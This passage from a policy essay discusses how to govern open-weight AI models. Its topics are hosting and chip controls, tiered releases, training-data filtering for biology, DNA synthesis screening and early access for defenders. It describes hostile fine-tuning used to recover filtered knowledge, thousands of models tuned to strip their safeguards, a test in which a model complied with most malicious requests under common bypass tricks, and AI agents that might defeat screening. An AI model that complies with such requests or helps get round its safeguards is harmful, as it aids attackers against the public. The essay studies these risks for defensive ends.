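The scope of a ban is hard to define in practice. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* gives three examples where it is unclear how a ban on Chinese models would apply: an American company running a model on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, and a derivative hosted in Europe. Duties for commercial hosts avoid some of these problems because they can apply to any sufficiently capable model, wherever it came from. A host would need to test the version it offers, so testing would also cover altered models that the original developer never tested.

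A criminal could get around such duties by using a careless host abroad. They could also rent bare chips and load the model privately, so that the cloud company sees only an ordinary customer using a few servers. Customer checks might reveal a stolen credit card or a false company name, but they wouldn't show what the customer was asking the model to do.

### What hardware rules miss

A smaller model may not need a cloud company at all. The memory needed to store a model's weights is roughly

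number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

in bytes. At 4 bits each, 30 billion parameters take 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make such models easy to run. The largest open-weight models are still far too big, but as developers fit more ability into fewer parameters, more of what people can do with AI will move beyond the reach of export officials and hosts. Efficiency gains also reduce the hardware needed for training, so any fixed limit on chips becomes less restrictive over time. Developers are also learning to spread training across many smaller sites, which will make large runs harder to find.

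American rules can also do little to control chips that other countries design and make without American technology. The November rule requires a licence before factories such as TSMC's can make many advanced chips designed by Chinese companies, but it can't impose that requirement on a factory that China controls and equips itself. China had only about 15% of the world's AI cluster performance in the 2025 data that Gomes cites, compared with roughly three-quarters for the United States, so the controls still apply to most of the market. But Chinese companies will pay more for domestic chips as American ones become harder to buy or rent.

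More effective monitoring is also more intrusive. A report on a training run concerns one company and one model, whereas a record of inference may contain a patient's symptoms or a lawyer's draft. Counting tokens is less intrusive than reading requests, but it reveals much less about whether someone is planning an attack. A limited rule could keep content private unless an automated filter found a serious warning sign, and even then require independent approval before officials read it. People's private work with these tools would still be under automated surveillance, and governments could later expand the list of warning signs.

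### Does the option expire?

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. *The Closing Window* examines whether governments could still impose such a halt if they later decided it was necessary. Its plan would ban training above a compute threshold, move most AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes powerful models easier to train. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

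The paper lists 15 ways governments could lose this option. It describes five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six more would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. The other four are reversible, and three of them are political, such as states refusing to accept inspections.

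Barnett argues that nobody will recognise the point of no return when it comes. Before training a model, developers don't know exactly what it will be able to do, and governments don't know how many hidden chips would be too many. Barnett therefore recommends tracking chips, keeping their production in a few places and developing monitoring technology now, before anyone decides on a halt.

The claim about irreversibility is convincing for weights and algorithms, because even a developer that honestly deleted a model couldn't prove to a rival government that no copies remained. The claim about chips is less certain. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the leading developers' share of computing power is growing, which should make the largest clusters easier to supervise. Barnett replies that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share, because a hidden cluster needs only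 enough chips for one dangerous model. This is right if that number is small, but the paper doesn't estimate it.

The plan also assumes, more questionably, that no catastrophically dangerous model exists yet. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes a model that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful successor. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to its use of AI in research, so some unreleased models may already be close to meeting that definition. In that case, the plan would have to include monitoring how companies run those models, which Barnett considers much harder than limiting training. The government would still have options, but fewer than the plan is meant to preserve.

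Future chips with built-in meters may also arrive too late to be relied on. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, it would be about 400 times lower by mid-2032, the earliest date on Ansari's schedule for widespread on-chip meters. The meters could still help governments supervise the largest developers, who will presumably keep using enormous clusters, but by then much smaller groups might be able to train models that only those developers can train today. Export records and customer checks are less reliable, but governments can use them now.

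Barnett describes the cost of acting early as relatively small, but McGuire expects the November rule alone to affect hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Barnett would go further by limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offering them cloud access instead. This would keep the hardware in large, trackable data centres but create the dependence on foreign providers that Gomes thinks drives countries away from supervised systems. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned about the harm the United States could do if it could "turn off the switch" overnight. A government that shares this fear has good reason to buy its own chips and download open weights while it still can, and each government that does so makes Barnett's plan harder to carry out.

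## Safer open releases and stronger defences

Controls on chips and hosting can slow the spread of a capable model, but they can't retrieve one that is already public. Some proposals therefore assume that dangerous capabilities will spread. They aim to make open-weight models safer before release, or to protect the targets of an attack, whichever model the attacker uses.

### Deciding what to publish

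Developers usually either keep a model's weights private or publish them to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) instead proposes a tiered approach, in which developers open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. At an intermediate stage, for example, approved researchers could study a model's internal workings without the developer publishing the weights. Zvi Mowshowitz supports such access in *AI #179 Part 2* but warns that the weights could still leak, as happened after Meta sent its first LLaMA model to researchers.

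Developers have no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to release openly, so one company may withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes an equally capable one after little testing. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. An attacker can choose the least protected model, so tiers work only if every developer of similarly capable models adopts them.

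Developers can also attach conditions to the use of a published model, but many don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face referred to an acceptable-use policy. About 61% had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants rights too broad to allow restrictions on use. Better licences would help honest companies understand their obligations, though they wouldn't restrain criminals.

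### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

Because anyone can remove an open model's refusals, some researchers have tried to keep hazardous material out of its training data, so that an attacker has much less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

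The experiment worked as follows:

1. A program searched the training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look, and went straight into the training data.
2. In the strictest version, the program discarded all the others. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the suspect documents for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones.
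3. The researchers tested the models on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself.
4. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice version of the test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version that never showed the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not harm their general knowledge or reading comprehension, and it took less than 1% of the training compute.

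The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main rival safeguard. Filtering could therefore help the many firms that might weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

It would not stop a determined attacker with good data. The hostile fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think data would be the greater obstacle, because the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. But another model that already contained the knowledge might be able to generate the training text for much less.

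The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, reduced this problem. No combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passage. Someone who can find the right passage needs the model less, but may still need help understanding what the passage says.

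These were small models, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through laboratory work. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Still, the method improves greatly on others. Casper, who helped lead the experiment, estimates in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that curating the training data improves resistance to tampering about tenfold. Such tampering is common. Casper also counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned to remove their safeguards.

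### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. In other experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

The group didn't test whether filtering prevents hacking, but its explanation suggests that filtering would work less well there. A developer can leave out specialised papers on enhancing viruses and still sell a good programming assistant. But much of the skill of finding software flaws comes from understanding software, so removing everything useful to hackers would ruin the assistant. Models can also learn to build exploits by trial and error, as Z.ai says GLM-5.3 did, and leaving out the written material wouldn't prevent that.

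Filtering may therefore reduce the risk of the most lethal attacks, but it does little about the hacking ability that open-weight models already have. It also has to happen before training, and nobody downstream can remove the knowledge as reliably, so a government that wants filtered models must persuade the original developers, including those in China.

### How open models should be

By 2025 OpenAI and Meta seemed to be settling on a compromise of publishing models behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss model two days before the stronger GPT-5. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that this would leave everyone renting the most capable AI from a few companies. It proposes that even frontier models be open by default, and that governments restrict one only if its risks are unacceptable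 and no measure with fewer drawbacks would reduce them. Developers might have to obtain independent tests before release and share the results with government institutes.

Part of that argument is now out of date. In August 2025 the essay said that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but a year later anyone could download a model that could build browser exploits.

An Astral Codex Ten essay also argues for leaving open models alone for now, because governments tend to ignore warnings but react strongly to the first real damage. It argues that AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small disaster would probably come first and lead to a ban. The essay concedes that bioterrorism is so rare that there might be no attempt between those two points. If attempts came at random about once every five years and the interval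 lasted one year, the chance of even one warning attempt would be only about 18%. The essay predicts that AI will make attempts more frequent and that hacking alone would alarm governments, but a wave of hacking might not lead them to prepare for a pathogen.

Keeping open models six months behind the frontier gives society time to prepare, but it doesn't cap what those models can do, because the frontier keeps moving. The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* instead considers a fixed level of ability. It estimates that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs cause harm would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over possible outcomes, so a 1% chance of ten million deaths a year would give the same figure. The estimate is a personal judgement, and the essay weighs it against how much open weights help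 safety research. If that research made an AI takeover less likely, it could save more lives than misuse would take.

Other proposals would have the United States publish more open models, on the grounds that Chinese developers will publish theirs anyway. American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would grant it only to laboratories that commit to regularly releasing capable open-weight models, after each model passes independent risk tests. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet performance and safety criteria. Closed developers could also sell the right to distil their models. Hedlin hopes the United States would then share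 with China its methods for making open models safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 US government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This gives a hospital good reason to prefer a model with better safeguards. But a criminal will choose the most useful model, and can remove an American model's refusals as easily as a Chinese one's. American releases would therefore help honest users more than they would hinder dishonest ones, unless developers everywhere adopted safeguards that resist tampering.

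The Manhattan Institute admits that an American model would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish. If a Chinese developer publishes a dangerous model, it may be impossible for an American model to meet both conditions.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks nothing can make highly capable open weights safe, because users can remove the restrictions. Filtering training data partly answers this objection for biology, since teaching a model material it never learned is much harder than removing a refusal. It doesn't answer the objection for hacking. In the summer of 2026, he expected open models to reach Mythos-level ability within a year. Society would then have to fix enough software flaws in time or live with the damage. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits.

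### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for such work an "adaptation buffer". It runs from the first demonstration of a capability until the capability becomes widely accessible, according to *Helen Toner*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent the spread of AI.

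Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already observed that restricting capabilities becomes harder as more companies develop advanced models, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. A simple formula shows the difference between the two approaches:

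expected harm = people with access × share who attack × chance of success × damage per success

Restrictions reduce the first term, while defences mainly reduce the last two. If ten times as many people gain access, defenders can keep the expected harm constant by cutting the chance of success from 20% to 2%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely on such defences even for catastrophic risks. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and returned to it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Governments could partly enforce the limits because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor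 regard restrictions on AI as brittle because these depend on a single chokepoint, and they favour resilience because it uses many defences, so the failure of one matters less.

That reasoning suits cyberattacks, because a company can restore its files from a backup and learn from the break-in. It is less reassuring about a pandemic, where one failure could be intolerable. Mowshowitz also objects that people can only prepare for the dangers they think of, and that sufficiently advanced AI will create others. Narayanan and Kapoor present AI as a "normal" technology as the median outcome, not a certainty. Anyone less confident in that forecast has reason to want some restrictions as well.

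### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, resilience uses a physical bottleneck, because laboratories often order genes from companies that manufacture DNA. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. They can do this whether the customer used a closed model, an altered open-weight model or a textbook.

American rules on screening cover only part of the market. The White House issued a framework for federally funded researchers in April 2024. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a federal health agency notice. The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms.

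Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

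The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills would extend the duty.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework | Federally funded life-science researchers | Replaced |
| NSTM-6 | Federally funded life-science researchers, and through them their suppliers | Issued; in full force from October 2027 |
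| S. 3741 | All suppliers selling to American customers | Introduced in January; not passed |
| H.R. 10197 | DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | Introduced in August; in committee |

The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would also add audits and tests by people posing as attackers. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as bipartisan. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

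Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders has unusually broad support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the open letter in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too, although their companies, unlike the AI companies, would have to follow the rule. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep selling in the United States.

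*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screen, and 90% of those catch a given dangerous order, a randomly chosen supplier would catch it 72% of the time. Someone who tried three suppliers would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one order filled, but a 98% chance that at least one supplier would notice. Screening is therefore much more useful if suppliers report suspicious orders and the police act quickly. The new policy requires these reports, and Monrad and colleagues are working on ways to pass warnings to law enforcement.

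Monrad and colleagues also warn that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new methods can assemble genomes from short fragments, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening systems unless those systems improve. Securing benchtop machines is essential to their plan, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full time.

### Whether defenders can keep pace

DNA screening is one example of how long a defence can take. The US government will have taken 29 months, from May 2025 to October 2027, to replace its screening rules for federally funded researchers. If open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, as in the British hacking tests, 29 months is at least four times as long as a new capability would take to reach them. The lag in biology may be different, but SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind there too. If Congress passed a law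 early in 2027 requiring universal screening, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposed timetable would give the Commerce Department until early 2028 to write the rule.

Software companies can move faster. In 2026 defenders had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That may be long enough to find and fix many flaws in a browser that updates itself, but it is much less likely to be enough for products whose owners must each install the fix themselves.

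Suppose a flaw affects a million machines and a patch is ready on the first day. If owners update 40% of the remaining machines each month, about 78,000 are still exposed after five months. The patch may also show attackers where the flaw is. Since GLM-5.3-Flash has turned known flaws into a working exploit within hours, attackers could be ready long before most owners have updated.

This problem is harder for hospitals and water companies, because they may be unable to switch off old equipment to update it. They can still keep that equipment on a separate network, store backups offline and practise working by hand. These precautions help against flaws nobody has found yet, but someone has to organise and pay for them.

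In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a government-wide resilience plan for computing, biodefence and cybersecurity as part of a framework for federal AI law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises the framework for describing years of institution-building in single sentences. Khan notes that there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

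### Who controls the head start

Defenders had those months in 2026 because Anthropic disclosed what Mythos Preview could do and gave selected defenders access. If Anthropic had said nothing, they might have learned of the danger only when GLM-5.3 appeared. If it had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model on the same day. The time that counts is

head start = date of wide access − date defenders gain access

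A frontier developer largely controls when defenders get access to its new model. Suppose it uses the model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model catches up six months after the release. Defenders would have a ten-month head start if the developer gave them access when internal use began, but only six months if they had to wait for the release.

California's SB 53 requires reports on risk, but it doesn't require developers to give the people who maintain vulnerable software access to their best models. The voluntary federal review gives the government up to 30 days of early access, but most of these tasks take far longer. Some of the companies with the strongest models have also stayed out of joint efforts. When Nvidia and other American technology companies launched an alliance to build open tools for defenders, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic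 and Meta weren't among them.

Even a cooperative developer may fail to give defenders useful access. Closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July, and the June export order cut defenders off from Mythos 5.

A legislature could require developers to notify designated defenders when a model reaches a defined level of hacking ability, and give them access for a fixed period before wider release. Each additional organisation with access would increase the risk of a leak or misuse, so the choice of defenders would matter. The maker of a popular browser would be an obvious candidate. A volunteer who maintains a small program used in thousands of other products might need the model just as much, but would find it harder to pass a security check.
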